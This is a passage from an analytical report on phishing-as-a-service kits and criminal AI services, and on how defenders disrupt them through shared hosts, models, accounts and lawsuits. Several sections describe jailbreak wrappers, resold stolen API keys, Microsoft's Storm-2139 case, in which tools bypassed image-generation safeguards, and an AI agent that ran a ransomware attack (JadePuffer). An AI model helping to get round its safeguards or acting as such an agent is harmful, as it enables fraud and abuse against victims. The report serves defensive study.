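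The rule also does not deal with offenders who are already inside an account. Microsoft advises cancelling the user's tokens as well, but warns that some can keep working for up to an hour afterwards. It therefore suggests temporarily disabling the account, even though this interrupts the employee's work.

### Blocking the servers instead

Huntress first acted against the infrastructure. According to CyberScoop, it added a rule blocking Railway's servers to more than 60,000 organisations' Microsoft accounts, which it had never done before. The block was fast and did not depend on recognising any of the emails, but it could also disrupt legitimate software hosted on Railway.

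The offenders could get round this rule by changing hosts. Huntress' *Microsoft 365 Device Code Phishing is Still Evolving* describes a second wave of attacks in 2026 that followed much the same procedure but came from a different hosting provider, BL Networks. Huntress does not establish that the same offenders were responsible. Even so, blocking device codes would have covered both waves, while blocking Railway's addresses would have missed the second.

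A vendor can also counter this kind of defence by making its infrastructure look less uniform. Railway told reporters that it checks for "correlations" such as repeated credit cards, shared code and overlapping infrastructure, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft 365 Under Siege*. A campaign that avoids these signals is harder to detect. So a shared host is useful evidence while it lasts, but a capable vendor has good reason to remove it.

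Changing technique is harder because a vendor has to build a new product and the buyers have to learn it. However, many vendors of relay kits such as Tycoon 2FA have added device codes to what they already sell, so their customers can switch to the other method when one fails. Okta, a company that makes login software, saw signs that some offenders had switched from relays to device codes.

An organisation therefore needs a defence against each technique. Passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key stored on the user's device, can defeat a relay because they work only on the genuine website. Passkeys alone do not stop device-code phishing, because the victim approves the attacker's request on the genuine website.

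### Customised builds and mixed kits

Buyers of one kit may attack in different ways if the vendor or the buyers alter it. Cisco Talos found an example in ARToken, a control panel that Talos links to EvilTokens. The two systems exchange information with their phishing pages in exactly the same format, and both use an unusual setting for keeping access to a stolen account. But ARToken encrypts its pages differently and has its own seven-part check to detect automated visits by security researchers. A detection rule written for EvilTokens' simpler check would probably miss ARToken.

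Talos attributes the difference to the way EvilTokens sold its products. The vendor sold its pages for screening out automated visitors separately, so buyers may have replaced them with something better. Alternatively, a rival may have copied the rest of the system, since anyone who visited the ARToken site could read much of its code. Either way, the customisation affected how easily defenders could find and study the pages but did not change the technique. Victims still had to enter a code at Microsoft's login page, so the block would have stopped both versions.

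Other buyers assemble an attack from several vendors' products. Microsoft (2026) reports that Tycoon 2FA's customers arranged their own emails and typically relied on other illicit services to distribute malware and profit from the stolen access. ARToken can import tokens that other tools have stolen, so a user could get into an account with a different kit and use ARToken only for the fraud.

Mixing products in this way makes whole attacks less alike but gives more pairs of offenders something in common. Suppose that every attack needs a phishing page, a host and an email sender, and that four equally popular vendors supply each. If buyers choose each product at random, only one pair of buyers in 64 will have all three in common, but 58% of pairs will share at least one. If four equally popular vendors instead sell complete packages, 25% of pairs will share everything and the other 75% will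 share nothing. Removing one vendor affects a quarter of the buyers in either case, but buyers who mix products lose only one part of their attack and can replace it without changing the rest.

To find out whether methods are diverging, researchers would need to group attacks by buyer instead of by campaign. They could then check every few months whether customers of the same kit attack more alike than customers of different kits. The kits may make this grouping possible. Talos found a fixed identifier for the operator in an ARToken phishing page, and similar identifiers in seized databases would show which buyer launched which attack. If methods were diverging, the effective number of page versions and techniques would rise within each kit's customer base, and customers of the same kit would eventually resemble one another no more than they resemble other offenders. More varied emails would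 not be enough evidence of this, because AI can vary the emails while everything else stays the same. The most practical warning sign would be a rise in break-ins at organisations that already block device codes.

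## Correlation in timing and scale

Attacks that use the same method do more damage if they also arrive together. Suppose a bank's fraud team can check 500 suspicious transfers a day. If criminals attempt 100 fraudulent transfers a day for ten days, the team can check them all. If they attempt all 1,000 on one day, half go through unchecked.

Buyers of a shared tool could bunch their attacks without planning to, because some events affect all of them at once. The vendor may launch or upgrade the tool, the tool may break down, or a defender may find a way to block it.

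### Launches, upgrades, outages and blocks

A launch usually produces a gradual rise in attacks, because customers sign up over several weeks and then have to find targets. An upgrade can have a more abrupt effect, because a rented kit runs on the vendor's servers and an improvement can reach every buyer on the same day. The vendor of EvilTokens, an AI-assisted phishing kit, added features quickly. Huntress' *Railway PaaS M365 token replay campaign* reproduces the vendor's announcement of built-in AI tools and describes its 24-hour support team, which could help buyers use new features.

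When a criminal service goes down, every buyer without a substitute has to stop. An outage at a shared supplier can also affect buyers of different kits. Microsoft, which disrupted RedVDS in January 2026, reports that many customers of the Tycoon 2FA kit had been sending their emails from RedVDS's virtual computers.

A defender's block, like an outage, can affect many buyers at once, but only where the defender can apply it. When Huntress barred logins from the hosting company Railway, it stopped 113 attempted break-ins by noon on 23 March. The block affected every buyer who was using Railway's servers, but it protected only Huntress's customers. If an AI company fixed the jailbreak behind a popular wrapper, the fix would protect everyone the wrapper's buyers might target.

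### The jump in EvilTokens attacks

EvilTokens is the best-dated example of a surge. Its vendor first posted publicly on Telegram on 16 February 2026. Huntress saw one break-in from Railway's servers on 19 February and two more on 24 February. On Monday 2 March, it saw suspicious logins at dozens of organisations at once. By 19 March the total was 344 organisations, or about 19 a day since 2 March.

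Other security companies noticed the change at about the same time. mnemonic has tracked the kit since early March and had not previously seen device-code phishing on this scale. Arctic Wolf also saw hundreds of affected organisations.

The size of the surge is less certain than its date. Vekaria, Archa and colleagues (2026) counted over 50,000 device-code campaigns from March to 4 May, or nearly 800 a day, in *OAuth Device Code Phishing Campaigns Surge with EvilTokens Toolkit*, written for the email security company Mimecast. Microsoft saw only 10 to 15 distinct campaigns a day from mid-March, according to Coralogix's *Evil Token*, so the two companies must mean different things by "campaign". Microsoft also reported hundreds of compromised organisations a day. At 200 a day, EvilTokens would have reached its final total of about 10,000 organisations in 50 days. Either that pace did not last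 until the takedown, or other kits were responsible for many of the compromises.

Several other explanations for the jump fit poorly. Huntress reported nothing similar on the previous Monday, so people returning to their email after the weekend probably did not cause it. Offenders did not need a newly found software flaw, because device-code login is a standard feature and the phishing technique was years old. News events are also an unlikely cause, since 24 of the 53 lures that Huntress sorted by subject concerned bids for construction work and 23 concerned shared or signed documents.

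The takedown of Tycoon 2FA is a more plausible cause, but it is more likely to explain the later growth than the jump itself, because Microsoft announced it on 4 March, two days after the jump. Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* describes strong similarities between that kit's old campaigns and recent device-code phishing, which suggests that some of its customers switched.

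The remaining explanation is the kit, either because buyers were ready to use it two weeks after the launch or because an upgrade made it more effective. The dates fit both possibilities, and it is hard to choose between them without a record of each buyer's first attack.

The number of buyers is also unclear. Three internet addresses at Railway produced about 84% of the suspicious logins. If each buyer set up a separate server, a few buyers caused most of the surge. If the vendor ran the servers for everyone, any number of buyers could have shared the three addresses. Huntress initially left open whether it was seeing one offender or many. Jamie Levy of Huntress later said on *The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast* that customers set up the phishing pages and the kit's back end then relayed the captured access through Railway. Her account makes it more likely that many buyers shared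 a server, but it does not give their number.

EvilTokens was also part of a wider trend. Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing* reports that device-code attacks rose by 1,380% between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026. By April, ThaiCERT was warning of a 37-fold increase and named Venom and DocuPoll among the other kits. The launch of EvilTokens cannot explain the whole year's growth, though it may explain the events of early March.

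### Separating the tool from the season

Different causes should leave different traces in the records:

| Cause | Buyers of the tool | Offenders without it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch or upgrade | Attacks rise soon after the release | Little change until rivals copy it |
| Outage or block | Attacks fall together | Little change, or a rise as they reach victims the buyers missed |
| Holiday or tax season | Attacks change on similar dates each year | The same change |
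| Major news event | Lures switch to the same subject | The same switch |
| New software flaw | Attacks rise after its discovery and fall as victims update | The same, for anyone able to exploit it |
| One very active offender | The rise comes from a single account | No change |

Microsoft reports that emails leading to Tycoon 2FA fell by 54% in January 2026, and suggests two reasons, a lull after the holidays and the loss of RedVDS. Phishing by QR code also fell that month, by 35%. At its peak in November, Tycoon 2FA was behind a third of QR-code campaigns. If that was still its share, and those emails also fell by 54%, they would account for only about half of the 35% decline. Other offenders were therefore probably less active too, which points to the season. Tycoon 2FA's volume had also dropped sharply in December, before the action against RedVDS.

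Despite the wider lull, business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain money or documents, rose by 24% in January. The evidence therefore suggests that both the season and RedVDS may have contributed to the lull, but it does not show how much.

The March figures are easier to interpret. Tycoon 2FA's volume fell by 15% in the month of its takedown, while QR-code phishing rose by 55% and business email compromise by 26%. A seasonal lull should have reduced all three, so it probably doesn't explain Tycoon 2FA's decline.

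Some surges come from a few large campaigns rather than many offenders acting together. Business email compromise attacks reached nearly 9 million in April, more than double any earlier month in over a year, and then fell by 62% in May. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) attributes the April peak to a few very large campaigns. A researcher who had only the monthly totals could easily have mistaken the peak for the effect of a common cause on thousands of offenders.

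A shared sender can create a similar illusion. On 17 March, a campaign sent more than 1.5 million emails to over 179,000 organisations. Microsoft believes all the emails came from the same sending tool or service, but the attachments led to pages run by three different kits: Tycoon 2FA, Kratos and EvilTokens. A count by kit would have shown activity rising among three groups of customers on the same day, when the likely common factor was the sender.

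The victims' working day also synchronises attacks. Fraudulent calls on Microsoft Teams, in which the caller typically pretends to be from the IT department, are most common between 14:00 and 20:00 UTC from Monday to Friday and almost stop at weekends. Offenders who share no tools still call when people are at their desks. Hourly or daily records will therefore be strongly correlated unless researchers first remove the normal weekly pattern.

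### How much a kit adds

The scale of a kit depends on how many people use it and how much each can do. Microsoft, which disrupted the phishing kit RaccoonO365 in September 2025, said each subscriber could enter up to 9,000 email addresses a day. The kit's Telegram group had over 850 members. If every member had subscribed and used the full allowance, they could have targeted about 7.7 million addresses a day, though actual use was probably far lower.

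The figures for Kratos, formerly called Sneaky2FA, come closer to measuring actual use. Kratos was a phishing kit for stealing Microsoft 365 logins, and the police did not present it as an AI product. On 20 July 2026, Germany's federal police, the BKA, and prosecutors in Frankfurt took it offline with American help. According to the authorities' figures in teiss' *German and U.S. authorities dismantle Kratos phishing kit, arrest developer in Indonesia*, more than 1,800 customers had bought access and ran an estimated 15,000 campaigns a month, each able to reach several thousand people. Trend Micro, which helped with the investigation, gives the same numbers of buyers and campaigns.

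Kratos's 1,800 buyers ran an average of about eight campaigns each per month, or more per active buyer if some had stopped using the kit. If each campaign reached 3,000 people, they would have sent 45 million emails a month. That is a large number for one vendor, but small compared with the 2.4 billion phishing threats Microsoft detected in June.

The FBI, Google and the network company Lumen acted in June 2026 against Outsider Enterprise, a platform for stealing passwords and card details. According to ThaiCERT's *FBI Partners with Private Sector to Disrupt Large-Scale AI-Powered Phishing Platform* (2026), the platform used AI to create phishing websites and may have links to the theft of more than 3.8 million card records. It had over a million web addresses, but that number is weak evidence of harm, because phishing operations constantly change addresses to avoid blocks and many of the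 addresses may never have caught a victim.

These totals do not measure how much fraud the kit added, because some buyers would have committed fraud without it. For example, if Kratos's 1,800 buyers would each have run two campaigns a month with other tools, they would have run 3,600 anyway, and the kit added 11,400. The true number without the kit is unknown. The campaign of 17 March suggests that some offenders already had access to several kits, and Levy thinks offenders may switch between kits. Losing Kratos would have inconvenienced these offenders, but a beginner who could not build a relay or find another vendor might not have run any campaigns.

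AI's contribution is smaller still, because a kit without AI can also operate at scale. SniperDz, which dates from at least 2015, was behind more than 140,000 phishing pages found in 2023 and 2024. To isolate what AI added to Outsider Enterprise, researchers would need to compare its users with those of a similar platform that built pages from fixed templates.

A single offender can also reach many people without a vendor. On 1 June 2026, one actor sent fraudulent emails to more than 67,000 users at over 42,000 organisations in less than three hours, using an ordinary Python script and Amazon's bulk email service. Some emails asked for lists of unpaid invoices, and others tried to redirect an executive's salary. Microsoft does not say how much money the actor obtained.

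### SniperDz and the pooling of stolen data

A vendor can also concentrate harm by keeping a copy of what its buyers steal, a practice this report calls pooling. If 1,000 buyers each steal 50 passwords and the vendor copies every theft, the vendor has 50,000 passwords.

SniperDz, the clearest case, gave away phishing pages, hosting and support, and its Telegram channel had more than 7,300 subscribers, according to The Hacker News' *Interpol takes down Sniper Dz phishing* (2026). Unit 42 found that the platform also collected the passwords its users stole. The team suggested that this was "perhaps" how the operators paid for the free service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Interpol Dismantles SniperDz Phishing-as-a-Service Platform*.

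The operators had another source of income. Group-IB's *Dismantling SniperDz* explains that they could redirect visitors who did not enter a password to other schemes, such as ones that put fraudulent charges on their phone bills. Each phisher brought in victims for the operators, even when the phisher's own attack failed.

Pooling makes the buyers' timing much less important. They may attack in different months with uncorrelated results, but the vendor can use or sell the whole collection on one day. Another criminal who broke into the vendor's server could do the same. That one decision would cause victims of unrelated phishers to suffer a second loss at the same time. The earlier correlation formulas for buyers' successes would not capture this second loss, because they do not include what the vendor does with the copies.

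The number of stolen passwords a vendor holds can exaggerate the danger. Passwords stop working when people change them, the same person may appear several times, and a buyer may have emptied an account before the vendor tries it. Published accounts of SniperDz show that it collected passwords, but not that anyone used them all at once. If a kit uses AI to search stolen inboxes, the emails and the AI's summaries pass through the vendor's system, and they could be more valuable to the vendor than passwords.

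### When software does the buyer's work

Buyers of most kits still do part of the work themselves, so their results vary more. One buyer might write to the wrong person, and another might lose interest. If software takes over the buyers' part of the work, each result depends less on the buyer and more on whether the software works.

In the earlier example of a kit that worked in a random half of all months, each of 1,000 buyers had a 20% chance of success in a working month, and the correlation between two buyers, r, was 0.11. If automation raised that chance to 80%, r would be 0.67. The monthly total would be either zero or about 800, instead of either zero or about 200. The swings would hardly change relative to the average, but the worst months would have four times as many successes.

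Automation can also put buyers on the same schedule. In the EvilTokens campaign, Huntress found a script renewing access to some accounts at 11 a.m. and 8 p.m. each day. Huntress recorded only 15 such logins, so the effect was tiny. But a vendor who set the same schedule for everyone would make buyers active at the same hours, even if none of them had chosen those times.

JadePuffer shows how much of an attack AI can now carry out. The name refers to both an offender and an operation that the security company Sysdig disclosed on 1 July 2026. Sysdig's report, quoted in Security Affairs' *JADEPUFFER*, calls it the first documented case of "agentic ransomware". An AI agent is a model that takes a series of actions towards a goal, and ransomware makes a victim's data unusable so that the offender can demand payment. The agent broke into a server through a known flaw in Langflow, a program for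 building AI applications, then moved to the victim's main database server and attacked the database. In a blog post quoted in ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*, Sysdig's research director said the agent also collected and reused credentials along the way.

Scholes (2026), in *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)*, reports that Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, thinks an apparently unskilled human still directed the model. The operation kept no keys for restoring the victim's data and gave no Bitcoin address for the ransom, so it could destroy data but was unlikely to make money.

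If a vendor rented out an agent that made those mistakes, every buyer's attack might omit the decryption keys, and victims would soon learn that paying was pointless. That one error would reduce the income of all the buyers, including competent ones, and correcting it could make all their attacks profitable. Buyers of a phishing kit depend on a shared tool in the same way, but buyers of such an agent would depend on it for nearly the whole crime.

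An agent could also make buyers less dependent on particular methods. JadePuffer's agent retried steps that failed, and an agent that can find another method when one is blocked is harder to stop with a single rule. Buyers of an adaptable agent might therefore share fewer failures than buyers of a fixed kit, although they would all still depend on the same model and vendor.

JadePuffer was not a criminal AI service, because there is no evidence that anyone sold it. When ZeroFox, a security company that monitors criminal markets, assessed the case in July, it had seen no packaged toolkits for agent-run attacks on sale and considered the code such agents produced unreliable. That assessment may become outdated, since agents are improving quickly. Later that month, Alger (2026) reported in *Security Experts Discuss the Evolution of JADEPUFFER* that JadePuffer had begun using ransomware to destroy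 AI models, so the offender was evidently still active and changing methods.

### Could many crimes become one very large event?

The most alarming possibility is that a common tool could turn many ordinary crimes into one event large enough to overwhelm defenders. The argument has five premises:

1. Many offenders use the same tool.
2. The tool lets even unskilled people do serious harm.
3. They use it at the same time.
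4. Their targets overlap or depend on something in common.
5. Defenders respond too slowly to interrupt them.

Some phishing kits are widely used, with thousands of customers for Tycoon 2FA and 1,800 for Kratos. But even these kits account for a smaller share of all phishing than some figures imply. Microsoft has said that Tycoon 2FA made up 62% of the phishing attempts it blocked in mid-2025, including more than 30 million emails in a month. Microsoft later reported 2.4 to 2.9 billion email phishing threats a month in the first half of 2026, and 30 million is only about 1% of that. The 62% therefore probably refers to a narrower category of phishing, and the effective number of tools calculated from it, about two, would apply only to that category. Criminal chatbots have far fewer known customers than either kit.

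The tools on sale have real but limited capability. EvilTokens led to 12,000 compromised inboxes. If it had between 370 and 730 buyers, as its income suggests, each buyer compromised roughly 16 to 32 inboxes on average. Such break-ins can ruin a small company, but they fall far short of a national emergency. An agent that could reliably carry out a complete ransomware attack would change this, and JadePuffer suggests that one is plausible.

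The evidence for simultaneous use is mixed. Among Huntress's customers, the EvilTokens surge produced 344 victims over 18 days, which is fast but not simultaneous. The 1 June email campaign reached far more organisations in under three hours, but one actor ran it. One person with a script can produce a burst within a few hours more easily than hundreds of buyers who each choose when to work.

An attack through the software company Kaseya is the best historical test of the remaining premises. On 2 July 2021, just before a holiday weekend in the United States, attackers used a flaw in Kaseya's VSA, a program that IT contractors use to manage their clients' computers. A contractor's copy of VSA could install software on every client's machines, so the attackers used it to spread ransomware from REvil, a group that rented ransomware to other criminals for a share of the ransoms. Kaseya estimated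 that the attack reached fewer than 60 of its direct customers but, through them, up to 1,500 businesses. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop closed hundreds of shops because its tills stopped working.

REvil had many criminal customers, but this event did not require them to act together. American prosecutors later charged one of them, a Ukrainian man, with carrying it out. The victims were hit at the same time because they depended on the same software. A large event therefore does not require wide adoption of a criminal tool, and the number of REvil's customers would have been a poor predictor of this one.

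The Kaseya case also shows that targets can overlap in two different ways. If a thousand offenders pursue the same company, they mostly interfere with one another. If they pursue different companies that rely on the same contractor or program, one weakness can expose all those companies. A shared AI tool would be most dangerous if it found such a weakness and gave it to every buyer at once, because the buyers' common tool would compound the risk from the victims' common software. But a skilled offender could exploit the same weakness alone, so the tool's main effect might be to make that skill available to more people.

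The speed of defence varied widely. Dutch researchers had told Kaseya about the flaw in April 2021, but a complete fix was not ready by July. Within hours of the attack starting, though, Kaseya shut down its own online service and told customers to turn off their servers, which probably helped keep the number of direct victims low. Against EvilTokens, Huntress's block on Railway came more than two weeks after the jump, going by the date in CyberScoop. That delay would have been far too long against an attack like the one on Kaseya's customers.

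The Kaseya attack did great damage without many offenders using a tool at the same time, and Tycoon 2FA had thousands of users without producing a single catastrophic event. The argument is coherent but unproven, because none of the cases described here meets all five premises. Its weakest point is the assumption that many buyers would attack at the same time.

### What limits the scale

Competition would reduce the harm if buyers chose the same victims. Two ransomware users who encrypt the same server cannot both offer reliable recovery, and a bank account holds the same amount of money however many people have its password. Doubling the number of buyers may then add little to the total loss.

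Vendors also have limited capacity. Kratos needed more than 200 servers, and EvilTokens needed support staff at all hours. If every customer launched a large campaign on the same day, the servers might fail, or the sudden traffic might attract attention. RaccoonO365's daily cap of 9,000 addresses per subscriber would have spread a large campaign over several days. Vendors of AI services that rely on stolen or resold accounts can also exhaust those accounts' usage allowances.

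After an account is broken into, someone still has to persuade a company to pay, receive the money and move it before the bank reverses the transfer. EvilTokens' users, for example, followed up on only some of their break-ins. AI can find an invoice and draft a message in minutes, but it does not create more bank accounts for receiving stolen money. A surge in break-ins may therefore produce a smaller and slower rise in losses.

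Finally, buyers want different things. Some steal logins to resell, others redirect salaries, and others extort companies. Most want to be paid without attracting a major police investigation, so they have little reason to join a high-profile attack. REvil's websites went offline 11 days after the Kaseya attack began, amid pressure from the American government. These differences make the buyers of an ordinary kit less likely to attack together. They don't restrain a vendor who has pooled the data those buyers stole, because the vendor can use the whole collection without their agreement.

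## The points many buyers share and who can act on them

A vendor who copies what 1,000 buyers steal gathers evidence against all of them in one place. Such a vendor is a shared intervention point, meaning something many buyers depend on that a defender can remove, change or watch. Other shared points are the model behind a service, the company that hosts it, its checkout and the forum or Telegram channel where it advertises. The defender may be a police force but is more often a company whose product the vendor misuses.

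A shared point is useful to defenders only if it meets all four conditions. Many buyers must depend on it, and replacing it must be slow or costly. Defenders must be able to see it and tell its criminal customers from ordinary ones. Someone must also have both the technical power and the legal right to act. For example, a model that every offender uses does not help defenders if nobody can switch it off.

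The effect of the first two conditions is easy to estimate. Suppose 1,000 buyers together commit 100 frauds a month, and 80% of those frauds depend on one server. Removing the server prevents about eight frauds if the vendor needs three days to replace it, and about 80 if the vendor needs a month.

| Point | Who can act | What they can see | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The company that runs it | Requests, accounts and network addresses | Quick for a vendor with several backends, slower if a jailbreak must be rebuilt |
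| Hosting | Hosting companies, domain registrars, courts | Web addresses and page code | Usually quick |
| Payment | Banks, checkout companies, cryptocurrency exchanges | Transfers and sometimes names | Slow for a bank account, quick for a cryptocurrency address |
| Sales channel | Telegram, forum administrators | Advertisements and the seller's history | Quick for an account, slow for a reputation |

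### The withdrawal of two models in January 2024

On 4 January 2024, OpenAI withdrew Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, which some criminal services used. It had announced the date six months earlier, and its aim was to retire old products, not to pursue criminals. Researchers had no control over the withdrawal, and it disrupted some services but not others for reasons unrelated to their success. It was therefore a natural experiment that tested how far criminal services depend on the company that runs their model.

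Lin and colleagues, who had obtained nine criminal services for the *Malla* study, checked them again in March 2024 and found five unavailable. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT had stopped working because the models they called no longer existed, and BadGPT and EscapeGPT were unreachable because their websites had shut down. Of the remaining four, XXXGPT ran on GPT-3.5, FreedomGPT ran on an open-weight model, and CodeGPT and MakerGPT were jailbreak prompts that needed no server of their own.

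All three services that used the withdrawn Davinci models disappeared, compared with two of the other six. That pattern proves little by itself, because if five of the nine had failed at random, all three Davinci services would have been among them about 12% of the time. The mechanism is much better evidence, since a program that sends requests to a missing model gets no answers.

Only four services in the study had listings that consistently received good reviews, and these three were among them, so they do not seem to have failed for lack of satisfied customers. WolfGPT cost $150 and Evil-GPT $10, each as a single payment, and the researchers received both as source code. A buyer could therefore have all the source code and still lose the service, because the model that generated the answers ran on OpenAI's machines.

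This shows that the vendors depended on OpenAI's model, but it doesn't show that withdrawing the model stopped them for good. They could have switched their programs to GPT-3.5, which OpenAI still offered. They would have had to add a jailbreak, but EscapeGPT was already running on a jailbroken GPT-3.5. The study did not follow the vendors or buyers to find out whether they switched. Vendors could also still open new accounts, and OpenAI could not withdraw models at will, since each withdrawal forces legitimate customers to move too.

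The market showed few outward signs of the loss. In March, 24 of the 25 original listings were still online, including those for the three dead services, so anyone who tracked the trade by counting advertisements would have missed the loss.

A company can also cut off a single customer by cancelling its API key. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe this as a kill switch for malware that gets new code from a commercial model while it runs. If every infected computer uses the same key, cancelling it stops that function on all of them. Some malware developers have prepared for this. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the operators of PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that uses Gemini to navigate the victim's phone, could send it a new key at any time. Malware could avoid needing a key by downloading a whole model, but a download of ten gigabytes or more to each victim's machine is hard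 to hide.

### Refusals as friction

Withdrawing a model is a drastic step. AI companies more often retrain their models or adjust their filters so that a known jailbreak stops working.

The Cambridge-led study of underground forums has the best evidence on whether this matters. Hughes and colleagues found that early success with jailbreaks gave way to widespread frustration after late 2024. Working methods became harder to find and usually lasted a few days to a week, although many forum members said the Chinese model DeepSeek refused fewer requests than its American rivals. Members then began sharing established jailbreaks for open-weight models that run offline. These models are "frozen in time", so a jailbreak keeps working, but they are slower, need expensive hardware and generally give worse answers.

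Hughes and colleagues argue from this that refusals have an effect even though determined people get round them. Each failed jailbreak takes time, and repeated failures discourage beginners and make it harder to build a large, automated business on someone else's model. The researchers present this conclusion as surprising for a paper that is otherwise critical of the AI industry. That criticism makes the claim more credible than it would be from an AI company.

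They also point to sellers who charged for fake nude images of real women. In 2023, one seller advertised them for $1 each. Few people would have paid if every public image generator had produced such pictures on request, so the price suggests that refusals were stopping some people from making the images themselves. The researchers propose tracking such prices to measure how well safeguards work.

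The argument has two weaknesses. AI companies can see jailbreaks posted on open forums and try to block them, so private ones may last much longer. Refusals also do little to stop requests that look innocent, as did most of the requests for coding help that forum members wanted to make to Claude in 2026.

Refusals could even make offenders more dependent on vendors, because someone tired of searching for a new jailbreak every week may pay someone else to do it. Ciancaglini and Sancho saw the market settling around a few durable sellers of jailbroken access at the end of 2025, which fits this explanation. If so, each fix directly inconveniences fewer offenders but moves more of them onto the same wrapper.

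If a jailbreak lasts five days and the vendor takes two to replace it, the wrapper works about 71% of the time. These short outages, like those of a kit that is down every weekend, add little to the variation in monthly harm. They should mainly reduce average monthly harm, an effect that a researcher looking only for correlation would miss.

### Banning accounts and resellers

Companies that run models can also close accounts, and their terms of service usually let them do so without going to court. OpenAI's published cases from 2026 include several fraud gangs. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes one that targeted men in Indonesia with a fake dating service, using a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. In August, OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked it from registering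 new ones, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. These gangs used ChatGPT directly, so each ban affected one group of offenders, whereas closing a reseller's accounts could affect all its customers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how thieves collect API keys and login sessions from public code, mobile apps, websites and infected computers. The thieves sell them to brokers, who supply resellers, and the resellers use each key or session until its allowance runs out or someone cancels it. Sophos saw one forum seller offering brokered keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and other members quickly endorsed the service.

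Other resellers do not need to steal anything. In August, the login company Okta described Poison Claude, a service that advertises cheap access to Anthropic's models. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports that the service's advertisements attribute the low price to free introductory credits, such as the $100 that Amazon gives new customers of its AI hosting service. If that is true, Amazon could raise costs for every reseller that relies on its credits by changing the terms of the offer, without having to identify the criminals.

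Google reports similar abuse of sign-up offers. In May, its Threat Intelligence Group described a freely available script that registers premium accounts, passes the tests meant to block bots, confirms a phone number and immediately cancels the subscription. Someone with a steady supply of such accounts loses little when a company bans one. Google recommends that AI companies look for the network traces of the gateways that pool these accounts, since a few of these programs manage thousands of disposable accounts.

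Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a reseller network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, in which a new account replaced each banned one. If the company found and banned 5% of the accounts every day while the reseller registered 1,000 new ones, the network would stay at about 20,000 accounts. If the company instead found a trait that all the accounts share and banned them together, the reseller would need at least 20 days to rebuild at the same pace.

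Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, and can demand proof of identity when it suspects resale. Even so, one ban may achieve little against a large customer of these networks that has other accounts in reserve. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training material for its own models. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to a second pool. Alibaba is not a typical buyer of criminal AI, but it used the same kind of intermediary.

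Published totals of banned accounts are a poor guide to criminal services. Two editions of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) show that banned accounts rose from 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. These bans cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The totals also count accounts, not people, so a reseller with 20,000 accounts would be counted 20,000 times. The eightfold rise could reflect more abuse, better detection or more automatic registration.

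Bans also affect innocent customers. Users appealed 398,000 bans in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000. That is about 11% of appeals but 0.4% of all bans. The true error rate probably lies between the two figures, because some wrongly banned users never appeal, and users who appeal are more likely than the average banned user to have been wrongly banned.

Prices are another way to judge whether bans are working. Google found that average underground prices for AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, according to SecurityBrief. Bans could have caused this by making accounts scarce, but Google also saw demand rise sharply, which would push prices up too. If prices rose while the number of accounts sold fell, that would be much better evidence that enforcement was reducing supply.

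Bans can raise resellers' costs even if they never close the market. Suppose a reseller needs 100 working sessions at any time and pays $35 for each, the price that one dealer on Exploit offers suppliers for the best Claude sessions. If each session lasts ten days, replacements cost $350 a day. If faster detection cuts that to five days, replacements cost $700 a day. The reseller must then charge more or accept a smaller profit, and buyers with little money may leave.

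Some fraud is hard to recognise from the requests alone. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on over 20 dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users, who paid for messages and believed everyone on the apps was real. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange Anthropic sampled, so refusals did little to stop the fraud. The studio's Claude accounts were easier to catch because most belonged to reseller networks that Anthropic was already trying to detect. The studio also used other companies' models for different tasks, so Anthropic had to share its findings with those companies.

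### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

A company can also take a reseller to court. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft called their network Storm-2139 and accused them of selling access to its Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses rent OpenAI's models.

According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the network had three layers. Creators wrote the software, providers adapted it and sold access at different prices, and users made images with it. The software relied on API keys stolen from Microsoft's paying customers. Requests passed through an intermediary server, which attached a stolen key and forwarded them to Microsoft, so they appeared to come from the key's owner. The tools also helped users bypass the image generator's safeguards. Users mostly produced sexual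 images, often of celebrities who had not consented, so the harm was abuse, whereas most of the other services support theft or fraud.

This server met all four conditions. Every user of the service sent requests through it, and rebuilding it would have taken some effort. Microsoft could see the traffic arriving from it and, as the owner of the abused system, had grounds to sue under laws on computer crime, copyright and racketeering. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft separately cancelled the stolen keys it had found and strengthened its safeguards.

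In response to the website's seizure, members of the group tried to delete instruction pages, the software's public code and parts of the remaining server network. After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, they speculated in their chat channels about who the unnamed defendants were. Some published personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers, and others wrote to the lawyers to blame fellow members. In February, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations.

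Microsoft concluded that it had disrupted the group's ability to run the service, and its announcements support that conclusion. They do not measure how many users stopped making such images or found another supplier. The case depended on a central server and a company willing to pay for the lawsuit. Amazon, Google or Anthropic could bring a similar case against a seller of stolen access to their models, but a seller who rents out an open-weight model may not be misusing any AI company's computers.

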